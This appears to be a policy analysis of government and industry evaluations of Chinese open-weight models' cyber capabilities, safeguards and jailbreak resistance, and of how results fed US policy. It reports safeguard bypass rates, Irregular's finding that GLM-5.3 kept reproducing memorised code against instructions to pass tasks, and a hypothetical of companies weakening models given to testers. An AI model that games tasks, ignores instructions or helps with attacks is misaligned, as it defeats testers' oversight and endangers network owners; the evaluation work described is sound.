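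The institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. The scope of this finding depends on how they accessed the model. If they used Moonshot's own service, they tested any filters the company had put around the model as well as its trained refusals. If another company hosted the model, or Moonshot had shared the weights, they may have tested only the refusals.

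### Why GLM-5.2 has two ExploitBench scores

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent in its July 17 assessment, but the joint page published six days later gives 24 percent. Neither publication explains the difference.

The 2.6-point gap between the two scores could be due to chance. CAISI gave a standard error of 0.9 points for the first score. If the second score had the same standard error and came from a separate run, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 25 times. The real standard errors are probably larger, because the stages of an attack depend on each other, so a model that fails early in a task loses many flags at once.

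A change in how attempts were counted is at least as plausible. CAISI's margins of error for all four models it tested on ExploitBench in July match what a simple formula gives for three attempts at each task, with every flag treated as a separate pass or failure. CAISI may therefore have averaged three attempts in July, whereas for GLM-5.3 it took the best of three. If the institutes had already taken the best of three for the joint page, GLM-5.2's score would have risen even with no change in its performance. UK AISI may also have run the tests with slightly different software.

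The gap is small compared with the differences between the models, and Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 by either figure. But it makes combining results from the two publications risky. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and CAISI had measured 38.1 percent for Opus 4.8. If one of those figures counts the best attempt and the other an average, the true difference between the two models is larger than it appears.

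### Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai said it was doing this because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.

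The new model had the same base as GLM-5.2, with about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). All of the improvement came from post-training, in which a developer teaches an existing model particular skills. In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model on Hugging Face, Z.ai called the cyber capability "emergent" and wrote that it had developed faster than expected. Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks, so the improvement was not entirely accidental, though the amount may have surprised the company.

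With the same base model, Z.ai needed only two months and more post-training to turn a model that rarely got past the early stages of an exploit into one that could complete several. Other developers might be able to make similar improvements to weights that are already public. Testing an open-weight model at its release may therefore reveal less about its eventual risk than testing a closed one, which only its developer can retrain.

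Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to a news agency story by Baptista and Chen. An observer quoted in the story saw these safeguards as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated in managing the risks of open weights. Critics replied that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and change the model. The critics are right about screening and monitoring, which are not part of the download.

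The delay could still have been useful, because it gave the security partners two weeks to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers could use the model without supervision. But two weeks is very little time to fix them, and many organisations take much longer to install a patch that already exists. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of depending on a few closed models like Mythos. Its case is strongest for developers who would never have qualified for Anthropic's restricted programme.

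### CAISI's GLM-5.3 result and the Japanese check

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on September 17, about three weeks after the weights were due. According to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model. GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16, or 61 percent, on ExploitBench, counting the best of three attempts at each task.

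The best independent check on that figure comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government agency for information technology. The institute published its results on October 30, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 described them in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute used the same 41 tasks and the same limit of 300 exchanges, but with one attempt per task.

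The first attempt went wrong, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any attack code it had written for them earned nothing. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4 percent of the exchanges. An agent may lose track of its plan if the software does not return its earlier reasoning to it.

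The institute then changed three settings. It sent the model's past reasoning back with each new step, included the reasoning it received in the model's context, and explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. Calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181, and GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, almost 14 times its earlier score. GLM-5.2's score rose from 2.80 to 3.37. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it could not tell how much each had contributed.

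The table gives all these scores as percentages. The figure for Z.ai is the company's own, which the Japanese institute cited.

| Tester | Attempts per task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 17 | Not stated | 21.4 | – | 38.1 |
| CAISI and UK AISI, July 23 | Not stated | 24 | – | – |
| Japan, original settings | One | 17.5 | 3.8 | 32.6 |
| Japan, revised settings | One | 21.0 | 52.1 | Not rerun |
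| Z.ai | Not stated | – | 54.4 | – |
| CAISI, September 17 | Best of three | – | 61 | – |

The revised Japanese score for GLM-5.2 is within half a point of CAISI's first result, which is good evidence that CAISI had set up the model correctly. CAISI had followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including the one for preserving the model's internal reasoning, so it seems to have avoided the mistake that spoiled the first Japanese test.

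CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 is nine points higher than the Japanese score, but the difference could come from how attempts are counted. Suppose a model completes an attack on a flaw in a third of its attempts, capturing all 16 flags, and captures six flags in the rest. Its average score is 9.3, but its best score in three attempts averages 13. The best score is a sensible measure of danger because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one working exploit, but it can't be compared with an average. For the same reason, CAISI's 61 percent for GLM-5.3 does not show that the model had overtaken Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2 percent in July.

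The improvement is clearer in the stages the models reached than in the averages. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level on eight tasks and achieved code execution on seven of them. GLM-5.2 reached that level on none, and Opus 4.8 on one. The comparison is slightly unfair to Opus 4.8, because the institute did not rerun it with the new settings. CAISI measured a higher score for Opus 4.8, perhaps because CAISI switched off system-level safeguards, but even that score was well below GLM-5.3's.

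The Japanese test was also cheap. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, or less than $100 for each of the seven working exploits. However, the exploits worked only against V8 running alone. Chrome runs V8 inside a sandbox, which keeps a compromised part of the browser away from the rest of the computer, and an attacker would need another flaw to escape it.

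### Anthropic and Irregular on GLM-5.3

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and it had restricted Mythos Preview because it considered a model with such abilities dangerous in the wrong hands. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards.

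The comparison has the same limitation as CAISI's tests, because Claude's safeguards include filters. Anthropic's findings are still believable, because other testers with no interest in selling Claude found much the same. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. The Japanese score of 52 percent for GLM-5.3 is also only five points below CAISI's score for Mythos Preview.

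The high bypass rates seem to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks. Anthropic tested a newer model and may have used more effective techniques, so both results could be right. The post-training that made GLM-5.3 better at hacking may also have made it more willing to help with hacking. Settling this would require running CAISI's 30 requests and 30 jailbreaks on GLM-5.3.

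Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks. The model refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once each, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In those three, it broke into internal services from a single compromised application, found other routes through the network, and wrote and repaired its own tools. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

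In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find deliberately added vulnerabilities in open-source code. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original version of a program can find an added flaw by looking for what has changed, but this does not work on code it has never seen. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to. For a company that wants to use the model as an agent, this failure to follow instructions may be a more serious problem than its hacking ability.

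Memorization could also have raised the ExploitBench scores. All 41 flaws are known, and the training data may have included analyses of some of them, or even working exploits. The Japanese institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had memorized its attacks or worked them out. Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up answers, but not from using memorized ones. Still, memorization is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because GLM-5.2 has the same base model as GLM-5.3 and completed no attacks. Unless Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on many more of these exploits in post-training, both models would have seen much of the same material. An attacker can also use memorized exploits against victims who have not installed the patches.

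### How far behind the American models

CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 agrees closely with UK AISI's. On 70 short hacking tasks, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at every level of difficulty, from technically minded beginner to expert. The two institutes work together, but they used different tasks here, so UK AISI's result is further evidence for CAISI's estimate.

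GLM-5.2 did less well in the network simulation. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long attack. UK AISI treated the simulations as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it had made no special effort to get the best out of them.

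Open models had also become cheaper to attack with. One attempt at the simulation cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at the developers' list prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make almost twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

The table shows how the estimates for the two GLM models compare.

| Tester and test | Model | Comparable American model or date | Approximate lag |
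|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, network simulation | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| Anthropic, exploit tests | GLM-5.3 | Close to Mythos Preview (April 2026) | A little over 4 months |
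| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Counting back from August, that is January or February 2026, around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6. But CAISI and UK AISI had already found the much weaker GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6.

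The choice of tests probably accounts for much of this. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3 improved most over GLM-5.2 in the later stages of exploitation, which ExploitBench rewards and Anthropic emphasised. An index that combines several kinds of hacking would give that improvement less weight. Irregular's results also suggest a longer lag for complete attacks on networks. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3.

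The lag that matters to a defender therefore depends on the kind of attack they expect. For a company that makes browsers, GLM-5.3 was perhaps four or five months behind the American frontier. For one worried about an intruder moving through its network, the gap was probably longer. UK AISI had warned in July that its four-to-seven-month estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 had nearly repeated that jump in exploit writing by August.

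## How the findings were worded and used in policy

NIST presented the hacking results of summer 2026 much more soberly than the DeepSeek results of the year before. It had announced the DeepSeek evaluation under a title ending in "Finds Shortcomings and Risks", with a quote from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The next four publications had neutral titles and quoted no officials. Politicians and think tanks still used CAISI's findings to argue about China, sometimes drawing opposite conclusions. In 2025, Lutnick cited the DeepSeek results as proof that American AI dominated. In November 2026, the chairmen of two House committees cited CAISI's work on GLM-5.3 as part of a warning that the American lead was no longer safe.

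### How the wording changed

The table compares the first five publications as they appeared on NIST's website.

| Model and date | Official quoted | "Adversary" used of China | Finding in the Chinese model's favour | Uncertainty stated | Narratives, cost or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Lutnick | Yes | Fast-growing use | None | All three |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | None | No | Little censorship outside Chinese | Narrative scores not comparable with September's | Narratives and adoption |
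| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | None | No | Usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini | Margins of error; one score partly imputed | Cost |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | None | No | Harder to hijack and jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models | "Probably", "appears potentially" | None |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | None | No | More capable than GLM-5.2 | "Preliminary"; overall estimate from one benchmark | None |

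The tone had changed by December 2025, when NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking without quoting Lutnick or mentioning adversaries. CAISI's political trouble in the spring of 2026 therefore cannot be what first caused the plainer style. Lutnick may have wanted to publicise the DeepSeek evaluation because it was the first published under the president's AI Action Plan, and later evaluations were less newsworthy. CAISI's staff may also have had more control over the later pages.

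The 2026 publications are also more technical, but comparing them with the 2025 announcement is slightly unfair. NIST put the formula, settings and margins of error for V4 Pro on the same page as the findings, while the methods for the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation were in a separate 69-page report. GLM-5.2 is a better comparison because it also had a short summary and a full report. In the 2025 summary, NIST called the DeepSeek models "far more susceptible" to both kinds of attack. CAISI's summary for GLM-5.2 called the security results "mixed" and warned that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it scores.

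CAISI also listed its own results for GLM-5.2 beside Z.ai's claims and commented where the two conflicted. It noted that Z.ai had published no results on cyber benchmarks, agent security or safeguards. This was fairer to the developer than the V4 Pro page, where NIST had left out DeepSeek's admission that its model trailed the frontier by three to six months.

But competition with China was still prominent. The first finding on the V4 Pro page is the eight-month lag. On the Kimi K3 page, NIST wrote four times that the model performed "significantly below" the leading ones, and listed the failure of its safeguards last among the main findings. Someone defending a company network would probably want to know about the safeguards first. The GLM-5.2 assessment even includes a short section on Z.ai's finances, with revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value that rose from $7 billion to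 $65 billion in about six months. These figures help a government follow a foreign competitor, but are irrelevant to whether the model is safe to use.

The sixth publication, on GLM-5.3, covered only cyber capabilities. Its main finding, as Fasano and colleagues quote it, is worded as plainly as those in the other 2026 publications.

### The political tests stopped appearing

CAISI published no results on Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives after December 2025. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the CCP, complained about this in a letter to Lutnick on August 13, 2026, and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship (Khanna 2026).

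Khanna's letter quotes the AI Action Plan more fully than NIST had. The plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models continues "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The political test that disappeared was therefore the one this instruction required. CAISI's tests of hacking and hijacking fit its other orders.

The plan also required CAISI to publish these evaluations only "as appropriate", a qualifier that NIST had left out too. CAISI could therefore have continued the political tests and kept the results inside the government without violating the plan. Khanna accused CAISI of refusing to publish findings, but he did not show that it had any unpublished findings.

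There are several possible reasons for the change, and none fits perfectly:

- **Lack of time.** CAISI published the V4 Pro and Kimi K3 results within a week of each model's release. But it had 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and still reported no political results.
- **The urgency of cyber risk.** The jump in hacking ability that April could explain the cyber-only reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but the V4 Pro evaluation had room for mathematics and cost.
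- **Changes of leadership.** The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Khanna thought the instability had affected CAISI's work on China, though the timing alone is weak evidence.
- **Less striking results.** After Kimi K2 Thinking's low score in English, CAISI may have decided that hacking was a better use of its staff, although the model's score in Chinese was hardly reassuring.

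Another possible explanation for the missing political results is an order from higher up in the government. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the pause as part of a wider effort to sideline the office. But the political results were already missing on May 1, a month before the president signed the executive order. CAISI then published three more assessments of Chinese models between July and September, so the pause either ended quickly or did not fully apply to them.

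The episode also showed that work on China was politically useful to CAISI. In the letter defending CAISI, Senator Budd's office argued that the agency's tests helped American businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". A Republican senator could make that argument without calling for regulation of American companies. This gave CAISI a reason to keep testing Chinese models, whatever its staff thought of the safety benefits.

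Losing the political tests may also matter for security. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Party. Separate tests of political questions and coding would miss this effect, and CAISI's published tests did not combine the two.

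### From American dominance to a closing gap

The administration's allies kept commenting on Chinese models while CAISI's language became more restrained. On July 17, the day after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, used the model's success to argue against regulating American AI. He said the United States would win if it kept to Trump's policies, and that the danger was "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of website coding and ranked above Opus 4.8 on Arena, a public leaderboard for chatbots.

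Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models at hacking. This is compatible with its leaderboard result, because a model can write attractive web pages without being able to write a browser exploit. Sacks's argument depended on there being a strong Chinese competitor, and the leaderboard supported that better than CAISI's results would have.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, instead said Kimi K3 was strong because Moonshot had used advanced American chips and distilled Fable 5 to build it, Just Security reported. CAISI's tests could not confirm either claim because they measured only the finished model's capabilities.

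In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the CCP published a joint report on Chinese models. In its foreword, the two chairmen cited NIST's finding that Zhipu's latest model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. They then wrote that the assumption that Chinese models were "safely six months behind" no longer held in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

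The NIST finding does not support the second statement. It ranks GLM-5.3 against other downloadable models and does not measure how far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed American models. For that gap, the chairmen relied on a report by an American developer, evidently Anthropic, that GLM-5.3 could build exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only five months before publishing that comparison.

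The July estimates for GLM-5.2 were more relevant evidence. CAISI and UK AISI both put its lag in hacking at about four months, though UK AISI found a longer lag for attacks on a whole network. The chairmen were therefore probably right about writing exploits, but their statement is too confident about cybersecurity as a whole.

The change in wording from "dominates" to "no longer holds" partly reflects progress in Chinese models. In 2025, DeepSeek's V3.1 was far behind GPT-5 at hacking, and a year later GLM-5.3 could write working browser exploits. Lutnick and the chairmen were describing different models, so both could have been right about the hacking results.

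But the same measurement can support both messages. If Chinese open-weight models stay eight months behind, as CAISI estimated for V4 Pro, a politician could call that a comfortable American lead. A bank's head of security could take it to mean that criminals will be able to download the abilities of today's best closed models in eight months. Both would be using the number correctly, because a lag measures the distance between two countries' models and stays the same if both become much more dangerous.

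In the think tank CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler similarly argues that governments should measure what Chinese systems can do "in absolute terms". A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is a threat even if an American model does it better. Remler thinks relying on rankings makes policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

The House chairmen's own example supports him. They wrote that in the autumn of 2026 an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. CAISI had found DeepSeek's models to be well behind the American frontier, but by the chairmen's account one of them was still capable enough to be used in this attack.

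Remler did not consistently follow his own advice. One of his main examples, the "12 times" figure from CAISI's 2025 hijacking test, is a relative measure and concerns a model that was a year old when he wrote.

CAISI moved somewhat towards absolute measures in its Kimi K3 assessment, reporting which stages of an attack the model could complete and what kind of network it could break into. These findings are harder to turn into a claim about which country is winning, but they can still mislead if people repeat them without the test conditions.

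### Results within 72 hours

Remler's first recommendation was that the Commerce Department publish a national-security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. He complained that the department had published only three assessments by June 2026, all of them weeks or months late. He overstated the delay for the V4 Pro evaluation, which came out seven days after the model.

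None of the six evaluations would have met his deadline. Two of them, including the one of Kimi K3, took seven days from the launch of the newest model they covered, and the other four took 31 to 40 days.

Some of the delay came after testing was finished. Remler, who had led AI diplomacy at the State Department, wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. If his account is right, the government was interested in testing Chinese models before the Action Plan existed, and faster testing would not have prevented the delay. CAISI also finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days before it published the results.

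However, a 72-hour limit would leave very little time to find mistakes like the unsuitable settings that spoiled the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3. The corrected run alone took about 74 hours. CAISI could save time by running tasks in parallel, but someone would still have to read the logs. If a government had published the first Japanese score on the third day, it would have wrongly told companies that GLM-5.3 was almost harmless, when it was one of the most dangerous open-weight models.

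The two evaluations that took a week show some effects of haste. CAISI estimated part of V4 Pro's hacking score instead of running every challenge, and it placed Kimi K3 on its chart using a single benchmark. A quick warning followed by a full assessment would be more sensible than a single deadline. CAISI and UK AISI took the first step with Kimi K3 by labelling their results preliminary.

### Testing before restriction

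In August 2026, Remler set out a fuller policy in Just Security. He opposed a general ban on Chinese models because a ban cannot remove weights that people have already downloaded. He also thought that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. He argued that the government should instead test the models, use the results to write standards, and then restrict particular models, developers or uses. He recommended doing some of the testing with allies, so that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the restrictions as protectionism.

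The standards would apply to both American and foreign models and cover jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Remler estimated that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing operation at CAISI. He noted that Microsoft was the only major cloud provider to have said publicly that it had specifically tested a Chinese model, which leaves many business customers with little other testing to rely on.

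This is a better proposal than an immediate ban, but Remler overstated CAISI's findings. He wrote that CAISI had found each new Chinese model to be more aligned with the Party than the last, in English and other languages as well as Mandarin. The published results do not show this. In December 2025, NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, and no more censored in Chinese than R1-0528, which was six months older. CAISI had published nothing on the subject since then, so Remler's standard for ideological alignment would also depend on a test that CAISI had stopped reporting.

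He also called the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak" and wrote that none would come close to meeting such standards. But a month earlier, CAISI had reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests and resisted every public hijacking attack it tried. GLM-5.2 might still fail because it writes exploits and answers sensitive biology questions, but it is too early to say, since no one has decided what counts as passing.

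OpenAI's gpt-oss may have been no better than R1-0528 at resisting hijacking, so a standard strict enough to exclude R1-0528 might also exclude gpt-oss if officials applied it equally. If they exempted the American model, companies would have good reason to doubt that the standard was about security.

CAISI's evaluations have no legal force of their own. NIST can issue guidelines, but only other parts of the government can make them binding. Remler's example is SP 800-171, NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information, which became a condition of contracts for defence suppliers. A standard for AI models could become binding in the same way. Cloud providers and large customers would adopt it voluntarily, and federal agencies would later require it when they buy software.

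The Commerce Department could act more directly through its programme for information and communications technology, which can restrict foreign products. Remler suggests the department could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese APIs. He gives two precedents. In 2024, the department banned the antivirus software of the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025, it restricted a whole category of technology for internet-connected vehicles from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

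Neither precedent depended on how well a product did in tests. The Kaspersky ban applied regardless of the software's quality, and the vehicle rule depended on who controlled the supplier. The department's Entity List is also not based on product tests. It restricts exports to companies that the department considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Zhipu is on the list, but a better score for GLM-5.3 on jailbreaking would not be a reason to remove the company. The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, two of the bills that Remler supports, concern chip exports, which CAISI's model tests do not measure.

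The evaluations were more closely linked to policy in 2025, when Representative LaHood hoped that the DeepSeek evaluation would win support for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Even then, the evaluation served only as an argument for the bill.

CAISI's measurements would matter more for a narrower rule. For example, an agency could allow an easily hijacked model to solve mathematics problems but forbid using it to run agents that read outside emails. The results for R1-0528 would support such a rule for models from any country, but the agency would need to publish the success rates behind the "12 times" figure and set a limit that American models also had to meet.

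## What CAISI could do without the developers

Remler's plan to restrict Chinese models according to their test results depends on CAISI being able to test models without their developers' consent. CAISI can mostly do this when the weights are public. To evaluate GLM-5.2, it needed only the published weights and instructions from Z.ai. But it needed help from OpenAI and Anthropic to compare GLM-5.2 with versions of their models that the public cannot use.

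### Who supplied each part

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives the fullest account of how the office runs a test. After downloading the weights, CAISI had to get the model running, which takes some skill with one this large. The model has about 700 billion parameters, which take up about 700 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each. An H200, one of the three types of chip CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill five of them, and the tester has to divide the model among the chips correctly. CAISI did this on rented cloud servers.

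CAISI took the settings from Z.ai's public documentation, such as how much text the model can take in at once and how much randomness to allow in its answers. It inferred from an OpenRouter listing that Z.ai was probably serving the 8-bit version. The agent software came from Inspect, the UK institute's testing program.

CAISI built five of the nine capability benchmarks itself, though four of those five reuse other people's hacking challenges or competition problems. Only PortBench is private. Two of the benchmarks CAISI didn't build came from OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.5 was in the comparison. There is no sign that OpenAI benefited, since GPT-5.5 scored lower than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on both.

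CAISI did more of the work itself in the security and misuse tests. It built HijackEval, the simulated workspace for its hijacking tests, and wrote the program that adapts hijacking attacks to a particular model. It also wrote the hacking and biology requests.

| Part of the GLM-5.2 evaluation | CAISI's contribution | What came from others |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Server set-up and checks | Weights, settings and mathematics prompt from Z.ai; rented chips |
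| Agent software | Its own version of ExploitBench | Inspect, from UK AISI |
| Capability tests | PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond, three mathematics tests | ExploitBench (Carnegie Mellon), GPQA (New York University), SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience (OpenAI) |
| Security and misuse tests | HijackEval, hacking and biology requests, attack-writing program | Hijacking attacks and jailbreaks published online |
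| Statistics | Ability scores and trend lines | Item response theory, from educational testing |
| American reference models | None | Access from OpenAI and Anthropic, with filters off for the capability tests |

CAISI also relied on Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up, which it did by reproducing the company's results for GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test, AIME 2026. Z.ai had published no scores for hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI could not check its set-up for those tests this way. Mistakes are also easiest to make in those tests, because the software has to pass tool calls and earlier reasoning back to the model correctly. For GLM-5.2, the later Japanese result provided the missing check for ExploitBench.

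### Help from DeepSeek's and Z.ai's competitors

In its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments, CAISI measured the capabilities of closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. Customers cannot normally switch these off, so the companies must have arranged it. They also decided who could use Mythos Preview. According to the Washington think tank IFP, even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps defend US critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks after the model's release.

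The filters could have changed the comparison substantially. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent on ExploitBench with its filters off, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. If the filters had stopped Opus 4.8 at the start of half the tasks, and those tasks were typical, its score would have fallen to about 19 percent and GLM-5.2 would have looked better at hacking. If filters had blocked enough of the American models' tasks, CAISI would also have estimated a lag shorter than four months, because GLM-5.2 would have matched a more recent American model.

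The true effect may be smaller. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured 32.6 percent for Opus 4.8, 日本時事新聞 reported, lower than CAISI's score but still well above GLM-5.2's. The institute used different settings and only one attempt per task, so the gap between its score and CAISI's does not measure the filters' effect.

CAISI could have avoided any dependence on the developers by using only American open-weight models as references. But gpt-oss was far behind the American frontier by 2026, so the comparison would not have shown how the two countries' best models compared.

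The companies' release decisions also affect where the American frontier appears to be. NIST's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only publicly released models. If an American company keeps a stronger model to itself for six months, the chart will understate the American lead in what laboratories can build, though it will still be correct for products on the market.

A company could in theory give CAISI a weakened model or leave some filters on. CAISI cannot inspect the weights of a closed model, but it would probably notice refusals and blocked messages in its logs. It would have much more trouble detecting that a company had made the model worse at hacking. It is not clear whether a company would want to raise or lower its score, since a high score makes its model look better than its Chinese rivals but also more dangerous.

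This dependence matters much less for findings about a Chinese model alone. CAISI did not need an American model to establish that GLM-5.2 wrote exploits without refusing, or that none of the 31 public attacks hijacked it. Such findings are the most independent part of CAISI's work because they require no one's permission, but its summaries tend to begin with a comparison to American models.

### What public weights allow

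Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on the same weights. UK AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cyber tasks without using the developers' services, and the Japanese institute ran CAISI's main exploit test on GLM-5.3. As UK AISI points out, a developer cannot change or withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. Someone who doubts CAISI's 2026 results can therefore test the same model years later, which may be impossible with a closed model once its developer retires it.

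A tester that hosts the weights can also send as many prompts as its hardware can handle. Automated attacks may need thousands of attempts, and a company might mistake them for real misuse if they came through its API. The developer can't close the tester's account or ask for changes to the report. DeepSeek could have replied to CAISI's findings, but it couldn't stop CAISI from publishing them.

The lack of contact also has a drawback, because a developer that sees a draft can point out a wrong setting, as Z.ai might have done when the Japanese institute's first test gave GLM-5.3 a score of less than 4 percent. A tester could get most of this benefit without giving up control by sending the developer its settings before publication and promising only to read the reply.

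Outside tests matter more because Chinese developers publish so little about safety. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published, model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those results were available by the time the model launched. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models.

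The companies may have tested their models and kept the results private, so these figures do not show that they skipped testing. The count averages 95 releases per company, so it must also include many small models and minor updates, for which a separate safety report would be less useful. The share for leading models could be much higher. Still, a business choosing a Chinese model will usually have no test results from the developer. CAISI's six evaluations covered several of the most capable Chinese models, but only eight in total, less than 1 percent of SemiAnalysis' count.

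### What the weights do not reveal

A model's weights come with no record of the data used to train it. A tester can look for memorised text, as Irregular did with GLM-5.3, but cannot list all the training data. DeepSeek has disclosed little about how it collected its data. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company describes the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train R1's base model as coming from diverse sources. Nobody answered when someone asked on a DeepSeek GitHub page what the company's web crawler was called.

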